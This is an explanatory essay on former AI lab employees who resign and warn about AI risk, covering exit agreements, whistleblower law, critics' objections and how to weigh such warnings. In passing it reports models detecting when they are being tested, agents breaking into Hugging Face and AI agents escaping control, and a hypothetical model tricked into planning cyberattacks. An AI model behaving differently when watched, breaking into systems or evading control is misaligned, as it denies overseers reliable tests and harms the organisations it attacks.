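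Other news besides Coxon's thread could have raised concern. Between the thread and the start of the Politico interviews, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. The Hugging Face break-in was also still making headlines. A national percentage isn't enough to separate the effects of these events.

Coxon may also have had an effect too small for polls to detect. If a third of American adults heard about him, and an extra 6% of them came to believe in a serious risk as a result, the national figure would rise by two points, which is less than the Politico poll's 2.2-point margin of error. To detect even a five-point change reliably, pollsters would need to put the same question to about 1,600 people before and another 1,600 after.

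So none of these polls is good evidence that Coxon changed public opinion, though they don't rule it out. A better test would use a survey that was already running on 8 September and compare people who answered shortly before the thread with similar people who answered a day or two later, before Amodei's essay came out on the 12th. Researchers could also find people who had answered questions about AI in the summer, ask them the same questions again, and find out which of them had heard of Coxon. But people who follow AI news were more likely to hear of him, and may have been changing their minds anyway.

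## What former employees are free to say

Contracts and laws limit what former employees can say. They can usually give their opinion of AI in general with little risk, but describing what happened inside the company is riskier. Until 2024, OpenAI's standard exit agreements even barred departing employees from criticising the company.

### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and equity

People who join a lab normally sign a confidentiality agreement. It forbids them from sharing the company's non-public information, such as training methods, test results and launch plans, and usually still applies after they leave. It doesn't stop them from criticising the company using public facts.

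A non-disparagement agreement is a contract that forbids a person to criticise a company, even with true and public facts. Companies tend to ask for one at the end of a job, often in return for severance pay. A former employee who has signed one can't safely repeat a newspaper's criticism of their old employer.

Lab staff also get much of their pay as equity, meaning shares or similar units tied to the company's value. Equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages. Someone who resigns normally loses whatever hasn't vested, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, and keeps the rest. Vested equity is pay for work already done, so few people expect to lose it for refusing to sign something on their last day.

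### How OpenAI's exit papers came to light

Employees leaving OpenAI could lose vested equity worth millions of dollars if they refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, or if they signed it and then broke it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. OpenAI seems to have used such terms since 2017, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

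Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit papers when he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. His first posts about leaving didn't mention this. On 11 May he revealed it in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, and added that his OpenAI equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later put its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. On 17 May Vox published Kelsey Piper's investigation of the exit papers. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Sam Altman posted that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity.

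Kokotajlo risked the money, though people often say he gave it up. OpenAI later told former employees in a memo that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed, and never would. He couldn't have known this when he refused to sign, so his refusal is good evidence that he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that he had a secret to tell. He wrote at the time that he was "not sure what I'd want to say yet", and that he still had confidentiality obligations from when he joined.

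Altman apologised and said he hadn't known that the exit papers threatened vested equity. Vox then reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those provisions. OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from them, except where the agreement was mutual. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five have publicly confirmed that OpenAI released them. Most of the others are presumably free to criticise the company now, though outsiders can't tell which have mutual agreements.

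Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. It began removing them in June 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. But these are company policies, and companies can change them. Bullock and Arnold point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that OpenAI's promises did not change the law that had let it propose such terms, and that any other lab could propose them too.

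The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on how they protect staff who report safety problems. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that these agreements can't prevent such reports. OpenAI and Google scored 7, while Meta and xAI scored zero because they hadn't publicly disclosed any such protection. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a zero whether a company silences its staff.

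### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did signed anonymously. Their anonymity is understandable given their complaints, but it meant that readers had to trust the named signatories about who the anonymous ones were.

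The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
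- They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The last demand went furthest because it would sometimes let people break their confidentiality agreements. The signatories accepted that staff should try a proper anonymous process first once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go public until then.

They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law couldn't help them, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. In a hypothetical example from Bullock and Arnold, a lab's tests show that users could trick its new model into planning devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the lab adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. An employee quietly tells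 a government agency, and the lab fires the employee. When Bullock and Arnold were writing, in June 2025, it was doubtful that the employee would have had any legal remedy, because it wasn't clear that the lab had broken a law.

OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", Stars and Stripes reported. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had set up for staff that spring. The hotline met part of the second demand, but the signatories had also wanted a route to regulators and independent experts.

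### What the law protects

The United States has special whistleblower laws for aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety, but none for AI. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tried to use financial law instead. In July 2024 they complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also argued that failing to keep public safety promises misled investors. As Wilson and colleagues point out, that argument would not protect staff at a lab that had never promised to be safe. The outcome of the complaint is not publicly known.

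The table compares newer rules that deal with AI specifically, as they stood in December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Proposed | In force for breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who qualifies | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors | Workers, contractors, shareholders and some others |
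| Former staff | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Protected disclosures | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of federal law, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act |
| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, people at the company with the power to act | Regulators, law enforcement, US attorney general, Congress, people at the company with the power to act | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies |
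| Press or public | No | No | In limited cases |

SB 53's definition of a "covered employee", reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves out most of a lab's staff. Late amendments narrowed the definition, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Coxon worked on pretraining, so he probably wouldn't have qualified even while he was at Anthropic. Staff outside the definition can still report violations of SB 53 under an older California law, but that law doesn't cover dangers that break no rule.

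The law refers only to an "employee", so it is unclear whether it protects someone who first makes a report after leaving. It does forbid labs to make contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting to the listed recipients. That should stop a lab from using exit agreements to prevent safety staff from reporting to the attorney general. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, says the law also bans agreements that stop staff from speaking publicly. But the list of recipients does not include the press or the public.

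A danger also has to meet the law's 50-casualty or billion-dollar threshold. Bullock and Arnold imagined cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars of damage, which would fall far short unless people were also hurt. Even the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face didn't trigger the law's separate incident-reporting rules. The following month, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*), so California's choices matter elsewhere too.

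The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced by the Republican Chuck Grassley with senators from both parties, would protect former employees much better. It would cover a case like William Saunders's, even though he had already left OpenAI when he told a Senate subcommittee about its security holes, and the holes may not have broken any law. The bill includes former employees and protects reports to Congress about security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. It would also void any contract that waived these rights, and a worker who won a retaliation case could get their job back with double the lost pay.

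Congress still hadn't passed the bill in August 2026. By then Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the amendment as the best chance of a vote. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would make state-level protections a national standard, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft would also restrict state laws for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

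The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act itself. The protections still depend on somebody breaking the law, but the act narrows the gap that the Right to Warn signatories complained about. It requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so ignoring a serious danger can be a breach before anyone gets hurt.

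The directive is also the only one of the three that can protect someone who goes public. The person must reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or have reported the breach to the authorities and got no proper response in time. People can also qualify if they have good reason to expect that the authorities would do nothing or that reporting to them would lead to retaliation. A resignation letter that only forecasts disaster wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't report a breach. Most frontier lab staff work in the United States, and an EU country's courts could probably do little for an engineer fired in San Francisco.

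### What silence and vagueness tell an audience

The exit papers show that OpenAI could have a serious problem for years without any of its many former employees making it public. Hundreds of people may have signed the papers over about seven years, but the public didn't learn of them until May 2024, after one person refused to sign.

A contract that discourages former employees from speaking can make their silence much weaker evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people who know about a dangerous practice leave a lab, and each has a 40% chance of speaking out. The chance that all ten stay quiet is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so their silence would be strong evidence that the practice didn't exist. If a contract cuts each person's chance of speaking to 3%, the chance that all ten stay quiet rises to 0.97^10, or about 74%, and their silence is almost no evidence at all. This calculation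 treats their decisions as independent. In practice, colleagues often wait for someone else to go first, which makes silence less informative even without a contract.

Praise loses value in the same way. When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, days before the Vox story, he wrote that he was confident it would build AGI safely. He may well have meant it, but OpenAI's standard exit papers still forbade criticism, so readers had no good way to tell.

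A contract can silence people even when a court wouldn't enforce it, because few people want to risk being sued by a rich company. Some staff also don't know their rights. One AI employee in an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues knew of no way to report a problem to the government and believed doing so would have broken a confidentiality agreement. A new law will do little for people like this unless they hear about it, which is presumably why SB 53 requires labs to notify covered staff of their rights.

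Confidentiality agreements also affect what kind of warning people hear. A former employee can publish a forecast that AI will kill everyone, because it reveals nothing about a company, but could be sued for saying that managers skipped a particular test in March. Most of the warnings the public hears are therefore forecasts it can't check. Helen Toner's Senate testimony was a small example, since she named specific failures at OpenAI only after the press had reported them.

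A vague warning may come from someone who knows something alarming and can't share it, or from someone who knows nothing specific. Sceptics will assume there is no evidence, while people already afraid of AI can imagine evidence far worse than anything the speaker has seen. Anyone can write "I can't say more", so it shouldn't add much credibility on its own. Companies also benefit from this uncertainty. OpenAI, for example, accused three researchers of mishandling sensitive information in 2026 without telling the public what the information was.

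Former employees can reduce this uncertainty without breaking their agreements. They can usually say whether they are under a non-disparagement agreement, now that the largest labs no longer require them to keep it secret. They can also say whether their fears depend on anything the public hasn't seen. Coxon did something like this when he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. Leopold Aschenbrenner did too when he described his sources as public information, his own ideas and gossip. Such admissions make a warning less dramatic, but readers then know they aren't missing much by judging it on the public evidence.

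### Reports that the public never sees

Protecting private reports to officials could make the authorities much better informed without informing the public. Suppose a safety engineer in California has proof that her lab lied about a test showing a catastrophic risk. If she posts about it on X, the lab may sue her, and readers will have to weigh her word against its denial. If she goes to the attorney general instead, SB 53 protects her. Investigators can read the test results and talk to her colleagues, so they have a much better chance than the public of learning whether she is right.

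An employee's report to the attorney general would be exempt from public records requests. From January 2027 the attorney general must produce a yearly report on what covered employees have disclosed, but the information must be anonymised and aggregated and leave out trade secrets. Readers might learn how many reports the office had reviewed that year, but not which labs they were about or whether any were true. The attorney general can, but does not have to, pass an employee's report to legislators or sue a lab for up to a million dollars per violation. A lawsuit would probably bring the facts out.

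If the engineer then resigned and posted that her lab was being reckless, her warning would look just like one from a colleague who had reported nothing and knew nothing. She could say that she had gone to the attorney general, but readers couldn't confirm it. If investigators had found that she was mistaken, readers might never learn that, and her warning would keep any credibility it had gained from her mentioning the report.

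Protecting trade secrets is a good reason for some of this secrecy. US law lets employees disclose them in confidence to government officials or a lawyer, but not to the press or the public. Still, as Wilson and colleagues argue, a finding that a model is dangerous needn't be a trade secret, even if the testing method is. An attorney general could publish a brief statement on whether an employee's report about a named lab was correct, without revealing how the model works. SB 53 doesn't require this, and its rule that the yearly reports be anonymised and aggregated favours less disclosure.

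## Objections to relying on former employees

Confidentiality agreements excuse some of the vagueness in resignation warnings, but some critics still fault the warnings for missing evidence. Many critics also argue that former employees profit from their warnings, made up their minds before they joined, or helped build what they now condemn. Unlike the complaint about evidence, these objections concern the speaker and don't show that the claim is false, but they still matter when readers can't check it.

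Most of this argument happens in the media. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that hardly any scholarly work rigorously argues against worrying about extinction from AI. The objections vary widely in quality. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes one critic who described the AI safety cause as a plot by America's financial elite to take over the world. The survey reasonably treats this claim as an empty attack on character.

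### Missing evidence

The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Jacob Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". She said he had given no proof of specific negligence that anyone could correct, and that this would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing about them that wasn't already public. Forlini made the fullest version of this complaint in a Fortune commentary. She wrote that Coxon hadn't identified a project to shut down or a leader who should go, and hadn't produced emails or screenshots showing that managers had ignored a warning sign. She thought his post might already have changed something if it had included more detail.

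Lorenz is not an ally of the AI industry. According to Obsolete, she had exposed a campaign that offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's AI as a threat. The group behind it, Build American AI, is the sister organisation of an industry super PAC (a US political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections).

The best reply is that screenshots and emails can't prove a forecast. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" later. He also said it was now "just a daily fact" that models can detect when someone is testing them, a claim that outside evaluators can check.

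But his thread also said that neither company was acting responsibly. That claim is about the present, and the critics have a point about it, because the only incident he mentioned, the break-in at Hugging Face, was already public. Jan Leike was more specific without publishing any documents when he said that his team at OpenAI had struggled to get computing power.

Forlini saw one advantage in Coxon's vagueness. Colleagues may find it easier to speak up if nobody expects them to prove anything. That is probably true, but it also makes speaking up easier for people who know very little.

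### Money and careers after leaving

Former employees can profit from a warning by starting a company, raising an investment fund or selling a book. The clearest case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast rapid progress in AI and later started a fund that bets on it. Whatever he intended, a persuasive forecast like his is good advertising for such a fund and could raise the price of the shares it holds.

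An interest like this favours only some claims. The fund gains if investors expect AI to advance quickly, but would probably lose money if governments decided AI was too dangerous and stopped it. So readers have a reason to discount Aschenbrenner's timeline, but much less reason to doubt his complaint about OpenAI's security. His bet on the forecast also suggests that he believes it.

Shares in a former employer mostly give people a reason to keep quiet, because strict regulation could lower the shares' value. Axios presumes that, unlike Coxon, earlier researchers who resigned over safety had stayed until their stock vested.

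Former employees can also make a job of warning people about AI. Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer, left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI can evade human control. He has since appeared in a video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make videos and other content about AI safety, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. Coxon told TIME that he also hoped to do public communication.

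Staying at a frontier lab is a better way to get rich than taking a job warning about AI, so these jobs don't explain why anyone resigned. They could explain why someone never becomes less worried, since a person whose job is to warn about AI would find it awkward to announce that the danger had passed. A person whose job is to sell AI would likewise find it awkward to announce that it is dangerous.

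Giving up money only partly answers the objection that former employees speak out of self-interest. Coxon lost his Anthropic shares and Daniel Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk, so it is hard to say they left for financial gain. But people also want attention and influence, and Coxon gained a lot of both. A reporter could help readers by adding a sentence on who pays the speaker now and which shares they still hold.

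### Earlier beliefs and a funded movement

Many people who work on AI safety have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses careful reasoning to try to find how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) explains that many members went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they already believed AI could either greatly benefit humanity or destroy it.

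In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had gone into the labs with his mind made up, rather than a programmer whose work had alarmed him. Goertzel's evidence is that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken effective altruist money, and that in 2022 he reportedly received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation that funds much of the movement. This evidence is fairly thin, and Goertzel himself calls the exact figure "online gossip". He also accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt.

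If the history is right, though, the objection is serious. Someone who feared AI before seeing the inside of a lab may have found nothing there to cause the fear, so their fear is weak evidence of what the lab is doing.

Political groups make a cruder version of the argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump call people in AI safety "doomers" and accuse them of holding America back and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Nolan and Forlini interpret these attacks as an attempt to discredit wider worries about AI before those worries lead to legislation.

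The accusers also have money at stake. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the super PAC Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026, however, groups on the other side had become a major source of election money. At least $5.5 million of that money came from donors who hadn't revealed their names, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Leike, by then at Anthropic, was one of the few named donors. He gave his own money, but to a cause that its opponents say will help his employer.

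A former employee's earlier beliefs about AI are relevant, but they can't settle whether the person is right. Plenty of people become doctors because they already worry about disease, and their patients still trust their diagnoses, although doctors find out fairly soon whether a diagnosis was right and forecasters of extinction don't. Earlier beliefs matter least when the speaker reports something they learned at work. Kokotajlo had written about AI takeover before he joined OpenAI, and his claim about Microsoft testing GPT-4 in India still held up. Earlier beliefs matter more when the speaker expresses general alarm, or when someone counts how many former employees are worried, because several people who learned their fears from the same movement aren't independent witnesses.

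The objection also doesn't apply to everyone. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades building the technology and said he had changed his mind about how soon it could surpass people.

### Builders who displace earlier critics

In March 2020 Maria Farrell, a writer who had spent years on the non-profit side of technology, published the essay "The Prodigal Techbro" in The Conversationalist. In the biblical story, the prodigal son wastes his inheritance, comes home ashamed and gets a feast, which annoys the brother who stayed and worked. Farrell's prodigals included Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Ross Lajeunesse, who worked at Google for about eleven years, several of them as its chief lobbyist in Asia, before publicly turning against the company.

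In "The Prodigal Techbro", Maria Farrell argued that former tech executives who became critics of the industry got far more of the limited attention and funding than activists who had never taken its money. She argued that this rewards people for taking a big salary first and developing a conscience later. It also narrows the debate, in her view, because former insiders tend to propose modest repairs that leave the industry in charge. She added that, unlike the prodigal son in the parable, they usually don't admit what they did or accept a lower status.

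Farrell repeatedly wished these men well and agreed that people need second chances. She was less patient in September 2020, after Netflix released *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary featuring former technology executives. In *Story ate the world. I'm biting back* (Farrell, 2020), she complained that the film crowded out people who had suffered harm or wrecked their careers by speaking up earlier. One reader replied that in the Bible's parable of the prodigal son, the resentful brother is the one in the wrong.

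Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google while Hinton was still working there, looks like the hard-working brother in an AI version of the parable of the prodigal son. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* recounts that in June 2023, a month after Hinton's departure made headlines worldwide, she questioned how seriously people should take worries about extinction. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit focused on AI fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into the two opposing AI camps had undermined policy at a time when civil rights needed more attention.

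But Gebru is a former employee herself, so quoting fewer former employees wouldn't necessarily help critics like her. People who built a system also know things about it that lifelong critics can't, and that is a good reason to listen to them about those things. Farrell's complaint about modest repairs fits only some former AI lab employees. Aschenbrenner didn't want development to stop, but Coxon suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary.

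Farrell's argument is about how journalists, funders and conference organisers distribute attention, so it could be right even if every former insider's warning were true. She advised former insiders to pass some of their invitations to people who had done the work for years. Someone who has just left a lab could do this by suggesting a second guest when a television producer calls.

### Alarm as advertising

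Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines it as criticism that depends on and adds to the hype about a technology. A critic who warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone accepts the industry's most flattering claim about its product. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* also argues that rules written for "wishful worries" about an imagined technology won't protect people from the "actual agonies" that the real one causes.

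*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists several ways in which AI companies can benefit from talk of extinction. It makes their technology seem sophisticated, encourages investment, lets executives dominate the discussion of regulation, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch gives a European example in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction from that May and then immediately praised voluntary rules designed by the big AI companies.

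Critics usually direct this objection at executives. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Dario Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI. The timing proves little, since a deal of that size was presumably under way before the essay came out. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls such warnings "doom trolling" and says companies could sell useful AI products without them.

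Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and the shares he gave up make that easy to believe. But even a sincere warning can be criti-hype, because it can make a company look just as powerful as a cynical one would. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon, weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, struck many people as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The article counters that influential people in AI, including Hinton, had been giving similar estimates for years.

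The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that fears about AI were decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic and so could hardly be a corporate PR stunt. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. His reply is good, but the more firmly former employees show that their fears are older than the companies, the better they support the charge that they were worried before they joined. Critics, in turn, cannot easily accuse the same person of having long held these fears and of inventing them to benefit shareholders.

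Vinsel's idea is most useful when a warning exaggerates what AI can do. Whether it does depends on what the technology can do at the time. The argument was stronger before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when escaping AI agents existed only in thought experiments. An accurate warning can also make a product seem powerful. A drug company's warning label does this, but the side effects it lists are still real.

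### Engineering skill and forecasting

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. They think such forecasts overestimate present technology and underestimate how complicated the real world is.

The second half of that criticism is particularly relevant to former employees. Goertzel, who otherwise gives Coxon little credit, calls him "the real thing technically" and mentions his silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But to predict that AI could kill everyone by 2030, Coxon also had to judge what rival companies, governments and armies would do. An engineer who trains models finds out within days or weeks whether a change worked, but nobody gets feedback like that on predictions about civilisation.

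A well-known example is Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become very good at reading some kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, whose work involves much more than reading scans.

Former employees can reply that nobody else has a proven record of forecasting extinction either. Any such forecast depends partly on how fast AI will improve, and people who train models should know more about that than most economists or political scientists. This makes them useful contributors to a forecast, alongside people who understand governments and war. It doesn't make any one engineer's forecast reliable, whether the engineer gives a date for extinction or says everything will be fine.

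### Grievances and broken rules

When a former employee criticises a company, readers may suspect a grudge. In the best-known cases, companies have been careful to avoid the word "disgruntled". Facebook and Anthropic played down the person's job, while Google and OpenAI alleged that people had mishandled confidential material. Company responses aren't always hostile, as Amodei's response to Coxon showed.

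A grievance is a reason for caution, because an angry person may exaggerate or leave out what they did wrong. But people often have a grievance because a company treated them badly, and they may be the best witnesses to that treatment. Readers can look for confirmation from someone without the same grudge. William Saunders, who had resigned rather than been fired, confirmed Aschenbrenner's complaint about OpenAI's security. Whether the security holes existed did not depend on whether Aschenbrenner had broken a rule.

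The objection that former employees breach confidentiality conflicts with the demand that they provide evidence. Frances Haugen could prove what she said about Facebook because she had copied internal documents, which companies generally forbid. A former AI lab employee has no proof without such documents, but bringing them probably means breaking a confidentiality agreement. Critics who make both complaints leave almost no acceptable way to criticise a lab from experience.

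The word "disgruntled" can also protect former insiders. Farrell imagined her prodigals dismissing the activists who had been right all along as "disgruntled outsiders".

### Executives and academics under the same objections

Most of these objections also apply to other speakers on AI risk. The table compares executives with academics who receive industry funding, and its entries are judgements about typical cases.

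| Objection | What it attacks | Executives | Academics with industry funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | The claim | Applies equally: they choose which internal results to publish | Applies less to published research, equally to forecasts |
| Personal gain | Motive | Applies more: large shareholdings | Applies, mostly as a reason not to offend the funder |
| Earlier beliefs | Independence | Applies to some, especially at Anthropic | Applies to some |
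| Helped build it | Right to the platform | Applies more: they are still building it | Applies if their research helped |
| Advertises the product | Effect, and sometimes motive | Applies more: they sell the product | Applies, even if unintended |
| Poor forecasting | Competence | Applies equally | Applies equally |
| Grievance or broken rules | Motive and conduct | Rarely applies, except between rivals | Rarely applies |

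Executives do worse than former employees on several rows of the table. Anthropic's founders also have the movement ties that critics criticize Coxon for, since two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in the company.

Academics do better, but industry money can affect them without anyone telling them what to say. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* warns that well-meaning academics who talk about extinction can unintentionally promote corporate interests. A related criticism would apply even to professors with no industry funding. In a 2024 essay summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel says academics who criticise technology too often study the latest hyped invention instead of technologies that are already hurting people.

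Kokotajlo worries that money and friendship make people go too easy on AI companies, the opposite of the effect critics describe. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt those companies. If he is right, some former employees are understating what they think should happen, and readers who discount their warnings for bias would be correcting in the wrong direction.

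## How much weight a resignation warning deserves

A reader who knows that a speaker may be biased still has to decide how far to believe them. When Jacob Coxon and his colleagues gave their warnings, Axios wrote that such claims were "impossible to validate or appraise", but that it would be reckless not to take seriously people who see unreleased models. Readers can be more precise by asking how much more likely someone would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it weren't. Economists and statisticians have tools for this.

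### What giving up money proves

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained why employers might pay more for graduates even if university taught them nothing useful. Employers can't see ability directly, but if studying is easier for able people, a degree can be worth the effort only for them, so employers can infer ability from it. Such a signal works only if it is worth sending for people who have the hidden quality and not for people who lack it.

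A resignation that costs an employee a lot of money is good evidence that they believe their own warning. Suppose that leaving a lab means giving up shares worth $1 million. An insincere employee who values public admiration at $300,000 would stay. A sincere employee may leave, partly because they care more about warning people and partly because shares are worth less to someone who expects AI to kill everyone within five years. The evidence is weaker if the person stood to gain more from fame than they lost in shares.

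But giving up money shows that someone believes a warning but doesn't show that the warning is correct. A person who has misread the evidence will give up the same million dollars as an equally convinced person who has read it correctly. Daniel Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk in spring 2024, when he thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2027. After leaving OpenAI, he founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that by January 2026 he had moved the 2027 date to the end of 2030.

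A sacrifice also supports some parts of a warning more than others. Coxon's lost shares are a reason to think he is frightened, but not a reason to believe 2030 over 2035, because he would have lost the same shares whichever year he had written.

Claims that colleagues can check are a different kind of signal. Jan Leike said that his team at OpenAI had struggled to get computing power. If that had been false, the roughly 25 people on the team would have known, and he would have lost standing in a small field. Lying would have been much riskier than telling the truth, which meets Spence's condition. A specific claim about something the speaker saw is therefore evidence that it happened, as well as evidence that the speaker is sincere.

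### What words alone can tell a listener

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the opposite case in 1982. In their model of "cheap talk", a speaker knows something the listener doesn't, gives up nothing to send a message, and wants something slightly different from what the listener wants. In the simplest version, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to take precautions that match the danger. The speaker, who knows the true value, always wants precautions slightly higher than that, say by 0.1.

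If the listener believed exact numbers, the speaker would add 0.1 to each. The listener would learn to subtract it, so the speaker would add more, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing. A rougher message still works. The speaker can say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the listener can respond with precautions of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the speaker wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so the speaker never gains by lying. If the speaker wants precautions at least 0.25 higher than the listener does, the listener can't learn anything even from the rougher message.

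A former employee who wants stricter rules than most readers do is in a similar position. Readers can learn from them that the danger is on the high side, but have little reason to treat "70%" as different from "50%". The same applies to executives, though their interests could push the number either way. The model assumes that the speaker knows how dangerous AI is, so it leaves out honest mistakes. Nobody knows how dangerous AI is, so real forecasts are less informative than the model suggests.

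### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a lab's staff have good grounds for alarm. Evidence with a ratio of 5 raises the odds to 5 to 4, a probability of about 56%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 changes nothing, however moving it is, and a ratio below 1 makes the claim less likely.

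A sincere warning is stronger evidence of danger because it rules out one explanation for a false alarm, that the speaker is making it up. Beyond that, the warning's weight depends on how often people at labs sincerely believe in a danger that isn't there, and the size of the speaker's sacrifice doesn't show how often that happens.

### An example with invented rates

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a lab would average 20 public warnings a year if its staff had good grounds for alarm, and four if they didn't. There would still be some warnings without good grounds because any large company employs some people who are mistaken, angry or worried about everything.

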